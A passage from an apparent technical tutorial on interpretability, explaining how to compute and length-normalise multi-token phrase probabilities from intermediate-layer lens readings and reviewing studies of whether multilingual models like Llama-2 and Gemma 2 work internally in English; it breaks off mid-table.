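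At the last layer, the score should equal the log probability that the full model gives the phrase, so comparing the two is a useful check on the code. This check won't catch a misplaced space. In most English text, the tokenizer attaches the space to the word after it, so the prompt should end at "a" and the phrase should begin with the token for *black* with a leading space. If the prompt ends with a space instead, the model receives a sequence that was rare in its training data. Zhong and colleagues end their prompts with an opening quotation mark, so the answer needs no leading space.

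### What does the product measure?

A reading for one token at layer ℓ is the prediction of a truncated model, in which the output step directly follows that layer. The truncated model is a complete language model, so it can also generate text token by token. Removing the layers above ℓ doesn't change the states at layer ℓ, because those states never depend on later layers.

The truncated model draws x₁ with probability p_ℓ(x₁ | q), then x₂ with probability p_ℓ(x₂ | q, x₁), and so on. The product of these probabilities is therefore the probability that the truncated model's continuation begins with the phrase. If we cut the example network after layer 2 and generated 100 continuations, we would expect about 18 of them to begin with *black hole*. This assumes that we sample from the full distribution. Cooper and colleagues sample only from the 40 most probable tokens at each step, which changes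 the probabilities in the product.

#### Why the scores add up to one

For all two-token sequences together, the total is:

Σ p_ℓ(x₁ | q) × p_ℓ(x₂ | q, x₁), over all x₁ and x₂

The scores of all two-token sequences add up to 1. For any given x₁, the probabilities of all possible second tokens add up to 1, so the total is the sum of p_ℓ(x₁ | q) over all first tokens, which is also 1. The same argument works for any fixed length. Llama-2 has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, which gives about a billion two-token sequences, so even a score of 0.001 is about a million times the average.

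The scores add up to 1 only when all the sequences have the same length. Every continuation that begins with *black hole* also begins with *black*, so a longer phrase can never score higher than its opening. Pimentel and Meister (2024) call this kind of score a prefix probability in *How to Compute the Probability of a Word*, meaning the probability that the text starts with certain tokens, whatever comes next.

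*Leading Whitespaces of Language Models' Subword Vocabulary Pose a Confound* (Oh and Schuler, 2024) shows how this distorts the probabilities of words. GPT-2's tokenizer splits *matron* into *mat* and *ron*. After "I was a", *matron* is more plausible than *mat*, but it can't score higher, because the score for *mat* includes the score for *matron*. The scores of all possible words can therefore add up to more than 1.

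Both papers propose the same correction, which takes into account whether the word ends there:

corrected probability = product × P(a new word starts after this word) / P(a new word starts at this word)

Here P is the total probability of all tokens that begin with a space. We could apply the correction at any layer, because the single pass also provides a reading at the phrase's last token. Zhong and colleagues' formula doesn't include this correction. Their prompts put each answer in quotation marks, so scoring the closing quotation mark as one more token would have a similar effect. With either step, comparing a two-token phrase with a five-token one still requires length normalisation.

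#### What "exact" does not mean

The probability is exact for the truncated model, but nobody trained that model to generate text. Like a single-token reading, the probability doesn't show what the full model will output or what it uses internally.

The phrase's probability also depends on the lens. With a tuned lens, the fitted map becomes part of the truncated model, so the same phrase at the same layer gets a different but equally exact probability. Any bias in the lens compounds from token to token. If the lens gives each token half the probability it should, a four-token phrase gets a sixteenth of the probability it should.

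### What does supplying the tokens give away?

When we score *hole*, the input already contains *black*. In the example, layer 1 gives *hole* a probability of 0.20, although it gave *black* only 0.01. A layer that has learned only which words often follow *black* could give *hole* the same probability without using the rest of the prompt.

The later tokens of a name or a split word are usually much easier to predict than the first, as in Gupta and colleagues' experiments with three-token answers. For this reason, Saji, Husain and colleagues (2025) analyse the first and last pieces of a word separately in *RomanLens*. They argue that the model has more to decide at the first piece and is usually more confident by the last.

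A high score therefore doesn't show that the model already represented the phrase at the end of the prompt. Two networks could both give *black hole* 0.18 at layer 2, from 0.30 for *black* and then 0.60 for *hole*, even if only one of them represents a black hole in its state at the end of the prompt. The other's state might represent only a dark object, which the network identifies as a black hole after *black* has appeared.

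Only the first factor comes from the end of the prompt. The others come from later positions, where the input already includes part of the phrase. The product therefore describes a layer across several positions. To find a whole phrase in one hidden state, we need methods that don't supply its tokens.

It helps to report the factors separately. Suppose a phrase's score rises tenfold between two layers. If the rise comes from the first factor, the state at the end of the prompt gives the phrase's first token a higher probability at the upper layer. If only the later factors rise, the upper layer is just better at predicting the phrase's later tokens when given the ones before them.

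The method also requires a phrase to score. When the right answer isn't known, Bayazit and colleagues generate short continuations from a middle layer and use a separate program to identify their language. They therefore don't supply any part of the answer, but each new token still depends on the ones before it.

### Other tokenisations and synonyms

The product gives the probability of one sequence of tokens, but several sequences can spell the same text. GPT-2's tokenizer turns *thanks* into a single token, but the tokens *tha*, *n* and *ks* spell the same word. The tokenizer's choice is called the canonical tokenisation, and only that one appears in the training data. The model still gives the other sequences some probability, because the softmax never gives a token a probability of exactly zero.

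To get the full probability of a text, we would have to add up the probabilities of all its tokenisations. Vieira, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models over Canonical Byte-Pair Encodings*, count hundreds of tokenisations for the string *Hello, world*, and the number grows exponentially with the string's length. In that example, the canonical tokenisation is also the most probable.

At the final layer, we can usually ignore all tokenisations of a phrase except the canonical one. *Should you marginalize over possible tokenizations?* (Chirkova, Kruszewski and colleagues, 2023) estimated the sum over all tokenisations by sampling. In most cases, including the other tokenisations changed the log probability by no more than 0.5%, though the difference was larger for text with long, complex words. For a phrase with a log probability of −10 nats, 0.5% is 0.05 nats, which changes the probability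 by about 5%. *Where is the signal in tokenization space?* (2024) also found that most of the probability is usually on the canonical tokenisation.

These results may not hold in the middle layers. Training pushes the final distribution toward canonical tokens but doesn't directly shape what the logit lens shows in earlier layers, where a different form of a word can dominate. When Saji and colleagues had Llama-2 7B translate the French word for *door* into Hindi, pieces of the Hindi word in Latin letters appeared between layers 20 and 29, before the Hindi script. Scoring only the Hindi-script spelling would have missed them.

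We can therefore also score the most likely variants, such as the phrase with and without a leading space or a capital letter. Each variant needs its own teacher-forced pass because the input tokens differ. We then add the probabilities, not their logarithms. If *black hole* has probability 0.18 at layer 2 and *Black hole* has 0.03, the total is 0.21.

We can add the scores of two sequences because a continuation can't begin with both, unless one sequence is the opening of the other. A continuation that begins with *New York City* also begins with *New York*, so adding the two scores would count it twice. Pimentel and Meister note that dropping the longer sequence solves this.

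We also have to decide whether to count plurals and other endings, which depends on whether we are interested in the exact phrase or the concept. For example, *black holes* begins with the letters of *black hole*, but if the tokenizer represents *holes* as a single token, the score for the tokens *black* and *hole* leaves out *black holes*. *Sampling from Your Language Model One Byte at a Time* (2025) describes a method that includes every canonical token sequence covering a given string, even if the last token runs past the end of the string.

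If we want to measure the concept, we can add the probabilities of synonyms in the same way. Saji and colleagues do this with start scores in one experiment, adding up the probabilities of all the tokens that could begin a word or one of its synonyms. But the total depends on how many synonyms the researchers think of. If a concept has five English synonyms and one Japanese word, more words count towards its English total, so a comparison between languages could reflect the word lists rather than the model.

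## How should phrases of different length be compared?

The tokenizer can also distort comparisons between languages. Each extra token multiplies a phrase's probability by a number below 1, so a word split into four tokens tends to score lower than a translation that is a single token. Researchers adjust for length in several ways, but these methods rest on different assumptions and can rank the same phrases in opposite orders.

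### How large is the effect?

Suppose a layer's reading contains no information, so each of the V tokens in the vocabulary gets a probability of 1/V. A phrase of n tokens then has this log probability:

log p = −n × log V

If a layer gives each of Llama-2's 32,000 tokens the same probability, a one-token word scores −10.4 nats (the natural logarithm of 1/32,000), a two-token word −20.7 and a three-token word −31.1. Each extra token makes the phrase 32,000 times less probable, even though the layer provides no evidence for one answer over another.

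Zhong and colleagues use the raw product without adjusting for length, and the three models they compare have different vocabularies, of which Llama-2's is the smallest. Swallow, which is Llama-2 with further training on mostly Japanese text, has 43,176 tokens, and LLM-jp, trained on equal amounts of English and Japanese, has 96,867. At an uninformative layer, each extra token lowers the score slightly more in a model with a larger vocabulary (10.7 nats in Swallow and 11.5 in LLM-jp), but a larger vocabulary also tends to split words into fewer tokens. If Llama-2's tokenizer split a two-character Japanese phrase into bytes, the phrase would take six tokens and score −62 nats at such a layer. In a model with a single token for the phrase, it would score between −10 and −12. Differences between models' scores for the same Japanese phrase can therefore come partly from their tokenizers.

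Early-layer readings are rarely uniform, and they can penalise long phrases even more than a uniform reading would. If a lens assigns probability 0.9 to a meaningless token, the rest of the vocabulary shares the remaining 0.1. In Llama-2, the average negative log-probability of the other tokens is then about 12.7 nats, compared with 10.4 for a uniform reading. *The Latin Substrate* (2026), a study of how models choose between writing systems, notes that early logit-lens readings can be poorly calibrated and uses only the last ten layers. This excludes the layers where length matters most, but a smaller penalty remains in the last ten.

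The raw product of token probabilities is the exact probability that the truncated model's continuation begins with the phrase, and longer continuations are less likely. But when we use the product to rank a layer's candidate answers, it is biased against answers with more tokens, because the number of tokens depends mostly on how common the word was in the text used to build the tokenizer, which has nothing to do with the question.

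### Ways to adjust for length

The same problem arises in multiple-choice tests that compare the probabilities a model gives to the text of each answer. EleutherAI's *multiple choice normalization*, a post from the group that trained the Pythia models, describes the raw score and three adjusted ones. We can compute all four at any layer by taking the token probabilities from a lens.

#### Dividing by the number of tokens

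The most common adjustment is the mean log probability:

mean log probability = (log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log pₙ) / n

Here pᵢ is the probability of the phrase's i-th token, given the prompt and the tokens before it. Raising e to the power of this mean gives the geometric mean of the probabilities, which is the n-th root of their product. At a uniform layer, the geometric mean is 1/V for every phrase, so the penalty for length disappears.

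Taking the geometric mean of the token probabilities assumes that each token is about as hard to predict as any other. But once a word's first token is in the input, the rest are often nearly certain. Suppose a word's first token has a probability of 0.01 and its other tokens are certain. The product of the probabilities is 0.01 however many tokens the word has. The geometric mean is 0.01 if the word is a single token, 0.10 if it has two tokens and 0.32 if it has four. The word's score rises just because the tokenizer splits it into more tokens.

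Adding a token to a phrase raises the geometric mean of its token probabilities if the new token's probability is above the current mean. The raw product is a fair way to compare phrases of different length if their later tokens are certain. The geometric mean is fair if later tokens are as hard to predict as the first, but most phrases fall between these two cases.

EleutherAI reports that OpenAI used the mean log probability for most of its GPT-3 tests. EleutherAI's own testing software leaves out this measure because it depends on the tokenizer. Two models could agree on the probability of every string and still get different scores if they split the strings into tokens differently.

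#### Averaging the probabilities

We could also average the probabilities without taking logarithms:

arithmetic mean = (p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ) / n

The arithmetic mean also gives 1/V at a uniform layer, but it is hard to justify as a measure of the whole phrase. The model has to produce every token to write the phrase, so one nearly impossible token should make the phrase nearly impossible. In an arithmetic mean, the other tokens can keep the result high. Suppose a phrase's first token has a probability of one in a million and its other three have 0.99 each. The truncated model would almost never write this phrase, yet its arithmetic mean is 0.74, compared with a geometric mean of 0.03.

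The arithmetic mean measures how well a layer predicts an average token of the phrase, given the tokens before it. For a long phrase, it mostly reflects how predictable the later tokens are.

#### Dividing by bytes or characters

The third option is to divide the log probability by the length of the written text:

score per byte = (log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log pₙ) / number of bytes

EleutherAI's software reports accuracy with both the raw score and the score per byte. Two models that give a string the same probability also give it the same score per byte, even if their tokenizers differ. Dividing by bytes assumes that a string's log probability should fall in proportion to its length.

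However, scoring per byte doesn't remove the bias at an uninformative layer, because a word's probability still depends on how the tokenizer split it. In Llama-2, a six-byte word scores −1.7 nats per byte if it is a single token and −3.5 if it is two. The adjustment is therefore better suited to a model's final output than to its early layers.

It also makes comparisons between writing systems depend on the unit. The word *music* has five letters and five bytes, while the Japanese 音楽 has two characters and six bytes. If both have a log probability of −3 nats, the scores are as follows:

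| Word | Per byte | Per character |
|---|---|---|
| *music* | −0.6 | −0.6 |
| 音楽 | −0.5 | −1.5 |

The Japanese word scores higher than *music* per byte but lower per character. If we count the leading space that is usually part of the English token, *music* has six bytes and the two words score the same per byte. EleutherAI describes its per-byte score as an average per character, which is accurate enough for English but not for Japanese.

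#### Dividing by the probability without the question

The last option compares the phrase's probability after the question with its probability after a neutral prompt, such as "Answer:". At layer ℓ, with q for the question and q₀ for the neutral prompt, it is:

adjusted score = log p_ℓ(w | q) − log p_ℓ(w | q₀)

At a layer where the lens's output is uniform, both terms are equal, so the score is zero for phrases of any length. Some of the lens's bias also cancels. For example, if the lens gives each token in the phrase half the probability it should, both with and without the question, the score doesn't change. The method needs a second run of the model and assumes that such errors don't depend on the prompt.

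The formula in EleutherAI's post subtracts each token's probability computed without the phrase's earlier tokens, but the post's description refers to the probability of the whole continuation, which requires those tokens. If we score *hole* with *black* before it in one term but not in the other, the adjusted score will include an increase that comes mostly from the word *black* rather than from the question.

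Even with the right formula, the score measures how much the question raises a phrase's probability rather than how probable the phrase is. A phrase that rises from one in a billion to one in 100,000 scores higher than one that rises from 0.1 to 0.6, because its probability grows by a factor of 10,000 rather than 6, even though it remains very unlikely. OpenAI used this adjustment for three sets of exam-style questions in its GPT-3 tests, and according to EleutherAI, the only reason OpenAI gave was that the results improved. That reason is of little help in research on intermediate layers, where we usually don't know the correct result.

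### One example, four rankings

Suppose a layer gives these probabilities to the tokens of three possible answers:

- A has two tokens, with probabilities of 0.04 and 0.50.
- B has one token, with a probability of 0.10.
- C has four tokens, with probabilities of 0.01, 0.90, 0.95 and 0.95.

For the last adjustment, we also need probabilities without the question. We assume that the first tokens of A, B and C have probabilities of 0.0004, 0.01 and 0.0005 without it, and that the probabilities of the later tokens stay the same.

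| Score | A | B | C | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product | 0.020 | 0.100 | 0.008 | B |
| Geometric mean | 0.14 | 0.10 | 0.30 | C |
| Arithmetic mean | 0.27 | 0.10 | 0.70 | C |
| Product with the question ÷ product without it | 100 | 10 | 20 | A |

Either mean completely reverses the order given by the product. C has the least likely first token of the three, but its remaining tokens are likely once we supply the first. Its log probability is −4.81 nats, of which −4.61 comes from the first token. Averaging divides this total by four, but leaves B's log probability unchanged because B has only one token.

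The score per byte could rank the answers in the same order as either the geometric mean or the product, depending on how many bytes each answer has. It would match the geometric mean, with C first, if every token had four bytes, and the product if all three answers had the same number of bytes.

If we cut the network after this layer and generated 1,000 continuations, about 100 would begin with B, 20 with A and 8 with C. To know what the truncated model would write, we should therefore compare the unadjusted probabilities. The adjusted scores aren't probabilities, because they don't add up to 1 over all phrases. A geometric mean of 0.30 for C doesn't mean that C has a 30% chance of being generated.

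### The effect of length changes from layer to layer

An adjustment that works at one depth can fail at another. Take a one-token word and a three-token word whose first tokens both have a probability of 0.01 at every layer. The layers differ only in how well they predict the second and third tokens of the longer word:

| Layer | Probability of each later token | By product | By geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|
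| Early | 0.01 | short word leads by a factor of 10,000 | tie |
| Middle | 0.30 | short word leads by a factor of 11 | long word leads by a factor of 10 |
| Late | 0.95 | short word leads by a factor of 1.1 | long word leads by a factor of 21 |

The geometric mean is fair at the early layer, where later tokens are as hard to predict as the first. At the late layer, the later tokens are almost certain, so the product is nearly fair. With either score, the long word's score rises relative to the short word's from the early layer to the late one, even though the relative probability of their first tokens stays the same.

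This is a serious problem for studies that compare languages layer by layer. If the short word is English and the long one is Japanese, a plot of the raw probabilities would show English far ahead in the early layers and Japanese catching up near the output, as if the model had moved from one language to the other.

In factual-recall tests by Gupta and colleagues, the first token of a multi-token answer reached the top rank several layers after the later tokens. The geometric mean could therefore rise well before the layer where the model is likely to begin the answer.

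### Does the mean over-correct in practice?

*Disaggregation Reveals Hidden Training Dynamics* (Michaelov and Arnett, 2025) compares the raw and per-token scores on a task with a known right answer. The task tests whether models prefer the correct verb form in sentences such as "The athletes near the bike know". People and models both make more mistakes when a noun close to the verb, here *bike*, differs in number from the subject, an effect psycholinguists call agreement attraction.

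The researchers tested small versions of Pythia, with 14 to 410 million parameters, at many stages of training. They had ten copies of each size, trained from different random starting points. A model got a sentence right if it scored the correct verb form higher than the incorrect one. For some verbs, the tokenizer has a single token for the plural form, such as *admire*, but needs two for the singular *admires*.

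With the raw score, the models at first preferred the one-token plural, whatever the subject. They then chose the singular more often after a singular noun, even when that noun wasn't the subject, and finally improved on all types of sentence. With the mean log probability, the two-token singular scored higher than the one-token plural in every case after the early stages of training, so the models would always choose the singular, which is correct only when the subject is singular. Michaelov and Arnett conclude that dividing by the number of tokens is too strong an adjustment.

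For example, suppose the plural *admire* has a probability of 0.01, while the two tokens of the singular *admires* have probabilities of 0.001 and 0.90. The plural is then 11 times as probable as the singular. But the geometric mean of the singular's token probabilities is 0.03, so after the adjustment the singular scores three times as high as the plural.

The early preference for the plural in the raw scores looks like the length bias, since a model at the start of training has learned almost nothing about which tokens to expect. But length can't be the only reason, because the models also preferred the plural at first for verbs such as *know* and *knows*, which are both single tokens. Plural forms are also more common in the training text, which contains *admire* about nine times as often as *admires*. The preference appeared sooner when the singular had two tokens, as we would expect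 if length added to the effect of frequency.

The raw score can fail on this task too. If a tokenizer split *admires* into *admire* and *s*, the singular could never have a higher product than the plural, just as *matron* can't score higher than *mat*. We would then need the correction for where a word ends.

These results come from the final outputs of small models, on one point of English grammar. They show that the mean can be badly wrong when a word's later tokens are easy to predict. The mean may over-correct much less in a network's early layers, where a lens often gives those tokens little probability.

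### An ambiguous formula

Lim, Aji and Cohn use phrase probabilities to study multilingual models, and their choice of score matters more than usual because their answers can be long. In one of their benchmarks, the answers are alternative endings to a short text. They describe the score as normalised by length, but the formula in their paper is a plain sum of token probabilities, with no logarithm and no division. Applied to A, B and C, the possible versions give these results:

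| Version | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of probabilities, as printed | 0.54 | 0.10 | 2.81 |
| Sum divided by the number of tokens | 0.27 | 0.10 | 0.70 |
| Geometric mean | 0.14 | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| Product | 0.020 | 0.100 | 0.008 |

The printed version can't be a probability, since it exceeds 1 for C. It also favors longer phrases, because every extra token adds to the total. The description suggests that the score actually used was either the sum divided by the number of tokens or the average of the log probabilities. These two scores agree on A, B and C, but they can disagree elsewhere. A phrase with token probabilities of 0.001 and 0.99 has an arithmetic mean of 0.50 and a geometric mean of 0.03. A phrase with 0.30 for both tokens scores 0.30 either way, so it ranks below the first phrase by arithmetic mean but above it by geometric mean.

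The formula also takes every probability from the same position, which is probably a mistake. As written, it would give *black hole* and *hole black* the same score.

Their prompts also contain the full text of every answer option, followed by a request for the letter of the correct one. Once we supply the first few tokens of an option, the model can copy the rest from the prompt, whether or not the option is correct. An average over the option's tokens will then mostly measure copying. If we compared an option with its translation into another language, the version that appears in the prompt would have an advantage.

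### What should a study report?

No single adjustment is right at every depth, so a study should report both the product and the geometric mean. The two scores disagree only when the shorter phrase has the higher product and the longer phrase has the higher geometric mean. If the longer phrase has the higher product, it also has the higher geometric mean, because its log probability is negative and dividing it by more tokens brings it closer to zero.

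So when the two scores agree, any milder adjustment, such as dividing by the square root of the number of tokens, gives the same ranking. When they disagree, as they do for B and C, the ranking depends on the adjustment, and concluding that the layer favours either phrase requires a further argument.

Readers also need the number of tokens in each phrase and, ideally, the probability of each token. For *black hole* at layer 2 of the earlier example, a full entry would list two tokens with probabilities of 0.30 and 0.60, a log probability of −1.71 nats, and a mean of −0.86 nats per token. In a comparison between languages, the average number of tokens per answer in each language would show how much length could affect the results.

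The most direct check is to repeat the analysis on pairs of phrases with the same number of tokens. The product and the geometric mean always rank the phrases in such pairs the same way. If English leads Japanese in the middle layers across the whole dataset but not in the equal-length pairs, length is a likely reason for the lead.

Pairs of phrases with the same number of tokens can be scarce, however. Few of the Russian words that Wendler and colleagues tested are single tokens for Llama-2, and those few are probably the most common. Even phrases with the same number of tokens may be hard to compare. Three tokens might be the bytes of one Chinese character or three separate English words, and the later bytes may be much easier to predict than the later words.

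When there are too few such pairs, researchers can use the other questions in the dataset as neutral prompts. They can score each answer after its own question and after several unrelated ones, then subtract the average log probability for the unrelated questions. The answer's tokens and the prompt format stay the same, so any difference in score must come from the question.

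## What have phrase probabilities shown about the language a model works in?

Large language models learn mostly from English text, but many of them answer well in dozens of languages. A popular explanation is that they work out the answer in English and translate it at the end. To test this, researchers give a model a non-English prompt and compare the probabilities its middle layers assign to the same answer in different languages. They call the most probable language the model's latent language, but it is much harder to show that the model actually works in that language.

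### English in the middle of Llama-2

Wendler and colleagues ran the first such test in 2024, on the 7-, 13- and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama-2. English made up 89.7% of the models' training text and Chinese 0.13%. The researchers chose 139 Chinese words that are single tokens and have single-token English translations, so that they didn't have to score phrases. The models had to translate words into Chinese from French, German or Russian, repeat a Chinese word, or fill a gap in a Chinese sentence. A typical translation prompt gave four solved examples, then the French word *fleur* ("flower") with its Chinese translation left blank.

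In the first half of the layers, neither 花 nor *flower* had any noticeable probability. The distribution over tokens was nearly uniform, with an entropy of about 14 bits out of a possible 15. In the translation and gap-filling tasks, the English word's probability rose sharply around the middle layer and then fell. The Chinese word's probability grew slowly, overtook the English word's, and jumped in the last five layers. All three model sizes showed this pattern. When the task was to repeat a Chinese word, Chinese rose alongside English, but when the word was German, French or Russian, English still rose first.

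Length can't explain the Chinese results, since both words in each pair are single tokens. Wendler and colleagues avoided the tuned lens because its training would tend to make it show the Chinese word early.

### Does an English reading mean that the model translates?

Wendler and colleagues suggest that Llama-2's middle layers represent concepts in a form that belongs to no language but lies closer to English words than to those of other languages. They did not conclude that the model translates into English and then into Chinese.

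A small example shows how this could happen. Suppose each hidden state has two numbers, one for the concept of a flower and one for an instruction to write Chinese. The unembedding row for *flower* is (3, 0) and the row for 花 is (2, 2). With RMS normalisation, the logit lens gives these readings:

| Hidden state | *flower* | 花 |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0), concept only | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| (1, 1), concept and instruction | 0.27 | 0.73 |

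*Flower* leads at first only because its row has the larger entry for the concept. The reading then changes from English to Chinese, although the network has translated nothing and neither number stands for English. A network that did translate from English could produce the same readings, so we need other evidence to tell the two networks apart.

### Models trained on Japanese

If English leads because it dominates the training text, training on a different mix of languages should change the result. In 2024, Zhong and colleagues compared three models with 13 billion parameters each. Llama-2's training text was 0.1% Japanese. Swallow is Llama-2 trained on another 100 billion tokens, 90% of them Japanese. LLM-jp was trained from scratch on 300 billion tokens, half Japanese and half English. The researchers tested the models on the same three kinds of task, using 166 words, each in English,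 French, Japanese and Chinese, and scored each word by multiplying its tokens' probabilities.

When the answer was in Japanese, Llama-2's middle layers favoured English, as before, while Swallow's gave noticeable probability to both English and Japanese. In LLM-jp, English was almost absent from the middle layers when the model repeated Japanese words or filled gaps in Japanese sentences.

The researchers then asked for answers in French or Chinese, which were rare or absent in the Japanese models' training text. LLM-jp's middle layers gave the Japanese word a higher probability than the English one when the target was Chinese, and the reverse when it was French. Zhong and colleagues conclude that a model uses whichever of its main languages is closer to the target. Swallow fit this less well, because in translation between French and Chinese it gave Japanese words higher probabilities when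 the target was French.

Part of the difference between the three models could come from their tokenizers. A smaller experiment on Swallow avoids this problem by using 30 English–Japanese pairs in which both words are single tokens. At layer 26 of 40, the top token was still usually the English word, so the tokenizer doesn't explain Swallow's English readings, at least for these common words.

The tokenizer also can't explain why LLM-jp's preference changed with the target language, because the English and Japanese answers had the same tokens each time, but shared spelling might. The test set includes *principle*, which is *principe* in French, 原則 in Japanese and 原则 in Chinese. When a layer raises the probability of the Chinese word, it raises the probability of 原, which is also the first character of the Japanese word. Likewise, a layer that raises the probability of a French word may also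 raise that of the first token of its English counterpart. Wendler and colleagues had removed words that shared their opening with the English version. Zhong and colleagues made sure that no Japanese word was identical to its Chinese counterpart, but the two could still share a character.

In a 2025 follow-up, Zhong and colleagues tested eight models specialised in Japanese, Chinese, French or Arabic. English-centred models with further training in one of these languages showed both English and that language in their middle layers, and most still favoured English. Models trained from the start on a balanced mixture mostly favoured their own language. The exception was Lucie-7B, a French model that sometimes gave English words a higher probability. The researchers attribute this to words that English and French share.

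Both papers also used questions whose answers depend on the country. When Llama-2 was asked in Japanese when the school year starts in Japan, its middle layers favoured "nine", for September, and the correct "four", for April, appeared only near the end. If the middle layers had held the right answer in English, they should have favoured *four* or *April*. This suggests that English-language text can affect the content of an intermediate reading as well as its language. But September may just be a common guess that later layers correct.

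### Do larger models work in the language of the prompt?

Lim and colleagues applied phrase scores to much longer answers. They tested Gemma 2 with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters and Qwen2.5 with 3, 7 and 32 billion. The questions came from three multiple-choice benchmarks: Belebele, which tests reading comprehension in 122 languages; mMMLU, which tests knowledge in 15; and mHellaSwag, which asks for the most sensible ending to a text in 10. At every fourth layer, they scored the answer options in the language of the prompt and in English translation, then took the log ratio:

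log ratio = log (probability of the native-language options / probability of the English options)

A positive value means the native language leads. In the three smaller models, Gemma 2 2B and 9B and Qwen2.5 3B, the native language led in the early layers and again near the output, while English led in the middle layers. In Gemma 2 27B, the native language led from layer 22 onward. Lim and colleagues report a similar change at layer 4 in Qwen2.5 7B and layer 40 in the 32B version. They conclude that larger models tend to work in the language of the prompt, while smaller ones rely on a shared representation close to English.

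They also argue that working in separate languages makes answers less consistent. For each language, they compared the log ratio with how closely the model's ranking of the options matched its rankings in other languages. These are the correlations for Qwen2.5:

| Benchmark | 3B | 7B | 32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belebele | −0.4 | −0.2 | 0.0 |
| mMMLU | −0.6 | −0.6 | −0.4 |
| mHellaSwag | −0.9 | −0.9 | −0.9 |

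Answers tended to be less consistent in languages where the native-language options led more. The correlations for the 32B model on Belebele and mMMLU were not statistically significant, and those for mHellaSwag are based on about ten languages.

#### How far could token counts move the ratio?

The paper gives neither the number of tokens per answer nor a clear formula for its length adjustment, so we can only estimate the effect. Suppose an English answer has ten words of one token each, and a layer gives each token a probability of 0.1. The native-language answer also has ten words, but the tokenizer splits each into two pieces. The layer gives the first piece 0.1, as in English, and the second 0.8, because the rest of a word is easy to predict. The log ratio then depends on the score:

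| Score | English | Native | Log ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product | 1.0 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 1.1 × 10⁻¹¹ | −2.2 |
| Geometric mean | 0.10 | 0.28 | +1.0 |
| Arithmetic mean | 0.10 | 0.45 | +1.5 |
| Sum, as the paper prints it | 1.0 | 9.0 | +2.2 |

The layer predicts the start of a word equally well in both languages, yet the ratio ranges from −2.2 to +2.2. Lim and colleagues decide the latent language by whether this ratio is above or below zero, so the result depends on the adjustment.

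Gemma 2 9B and 27B share a tokenizer, so token counts alone can't explain a difference between them. But the same count could affect their scores differently, because a larger model may predict the later tokens of a word better or at an earlier layer. Copying could also raise the native-language scores, because the prompt contained the native-language options in full but not their English translations.

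Token counts could also produce the negative correlations. Tokenizers split text in rare languages into more pieces, and models usually answer less reliably in those languages. If extra pieces raise the native-language score, as happens with the averages in the example, rare languages will have both a high log ratio and inconsistent answers, whatever language the model works in.

Lim and colleagues also compared the models without using answer scores, by plotting the hidden states for 50 Belebele questions in several languages. In Gemma 2 9B, the states for most languages overlapped between layers 18 and 38. In the 27B model, they overlapped only partly, between layers 14 and 26, and then formed tight groups by language. This is evidence that the two models differ, but a hidden state can carry information about the prompt's language even if the model isn't working in that language.

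#### Are the English answers better?

Lim and colleagues also treated each layer's highest-scoring option as its answer. These answers were noisy, but in the upper layers they were right more often than chance. In most cases, they were more accurate when the options were in English than when they were in the prompt's language. The model could not have copied the English options, so accuracy on them is better evidence than the log ratio that the states support English answers. The accuracy gap between the languages is harder to interpret, because copying raises the scores of all the options in the prompt's language, right or wrong, and may hide the differences between them.

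The final experiment changed the hidden states. For each language, the researchers averaged the difference between the hidden states for the same questions in English and in that language. They added this vector to the state at the end of new prompts. In Gemma 2 2B, adding two to three times the vector raised accuracy the most and brought the answers closer to those the model gave in English. Subtracting it lowered accuracy. On Belebele, low-resource languages in Latin script gained the most. Larger models gained less, and on two of the benchmarks Qwen2.5 32B's answers became more consistent with its English answers but less accurate.

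So making a small model's states more like those for English prompts can help it answer. But the model probably also interprets English prompts more accurately, and the vector may carry some of that advantage as well as the difference in language.

### The opposite result for Gemma 2

Schut, Gal and Farquhar (2025), in *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?*, also tested the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 2, which had the strongest tendency toward English of their four models. They had each model write 720 sentences, then checked whether the English equivalent of each word appeared in the logit-lens readings. For Mandarin, the equivalent appeared for 71% of words in Gemma 2 27B, 69% in Mixtral-8x22B, 55% in Llama 3.1 70B and 41% in Aya-23-35B, the model trained on the most languages. English equivalents appeared mostly for nouns and verbs, and in Llama and Aya they rarely appeared for words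 such as *the*.

Schut and colleagues look for an English word among the readings, while Lim and colleagues compare average probabilities over whole answers. A model could therefore show an English word for most nouns and still have a positive log ratio. A statement such as "Gemma 2 27B works in the native language" is incomplete without the task and the score.

Schut and colleagues also steered the models toward topics such as animals, using vectors computed from sentences about the topic. When the output had to be in French, German, Dutch or Mandarin, vectors from English sentences generally worked better than vectors from sentences in the output language. This suggests that the representation of a topic isn't completely independent of language, because if it were, the language of the sentences shouldn't matter.

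### Do other probes find the same language?

The evidence for latent languages so far has all come from the logit lens. Bayazit and colleagues applied three probes to the same hidden states: the logit lens, the tuned lens, and a geometric probe that ignores the vocabulary. The geometric probe uses up to 100 prompts per language to estimate where each language's states usually lie at each layer, then matches a new state to the language whose typical states it most resembles.

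One study compared the logit lens, the tuned lens and a geometric probe on 882 exam questions in ten languages other than English. For the two lenses, it identified the language of short continuations from a middle layer. In the upper half of the layers, the logit lens gave English much more probability than the other two probes did, while they mostly favoured the language of the question. The difference in English probability was largest in models of moderate multilingual ability, such as Llama 3.1 8B.

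Bayazit and colleagues followed Apertus-8B, a highly multilingual model, through its training from 210 billion to 4 trillion tokens. In the late layers, the logit lens and the geometric probe each came to assign their top language an average probability of about 0.9, but the top language was seldom the same for both.

The probes measure different things, so these results don't show that the logit lens is wrong. The geometric probe learns from text in each language, so it should favour Turkish when the prompt is Turkish, even if an English word is the easiest one to read from the state. The tuned lens favours the output language because its training rewards doing so. Bayazit and colleagues say they can't determine which probe best reflects the model's computation, because no correct answer is known.

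The differences between models held up better. When the researchers scored known answers with the logit lens, as Wendler and colleagues had, English competed strongly in Llama-2 7B, less in Aya-23-8B and least in Apertus-8B. Changing the questions' subject or the candidate languages affected the results much less than changing the model or the probe.

### Can the fitting text choose the language?

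The tuned lens and the Jacobian lens have another problem, because both learn their corrections from a body of text. He, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Readout Prism*, fitted Jacobian lenses on English, Chinese or German text, with 100 passages each, then read identical hidden states with different lenses. They used 80 test prompts for most comparisons and 90 for English and German. This is how often the top token differed across the four layers they tested in each model:

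| Model | Texts used to fit the two lenses | Different top token |
|---|---|---|
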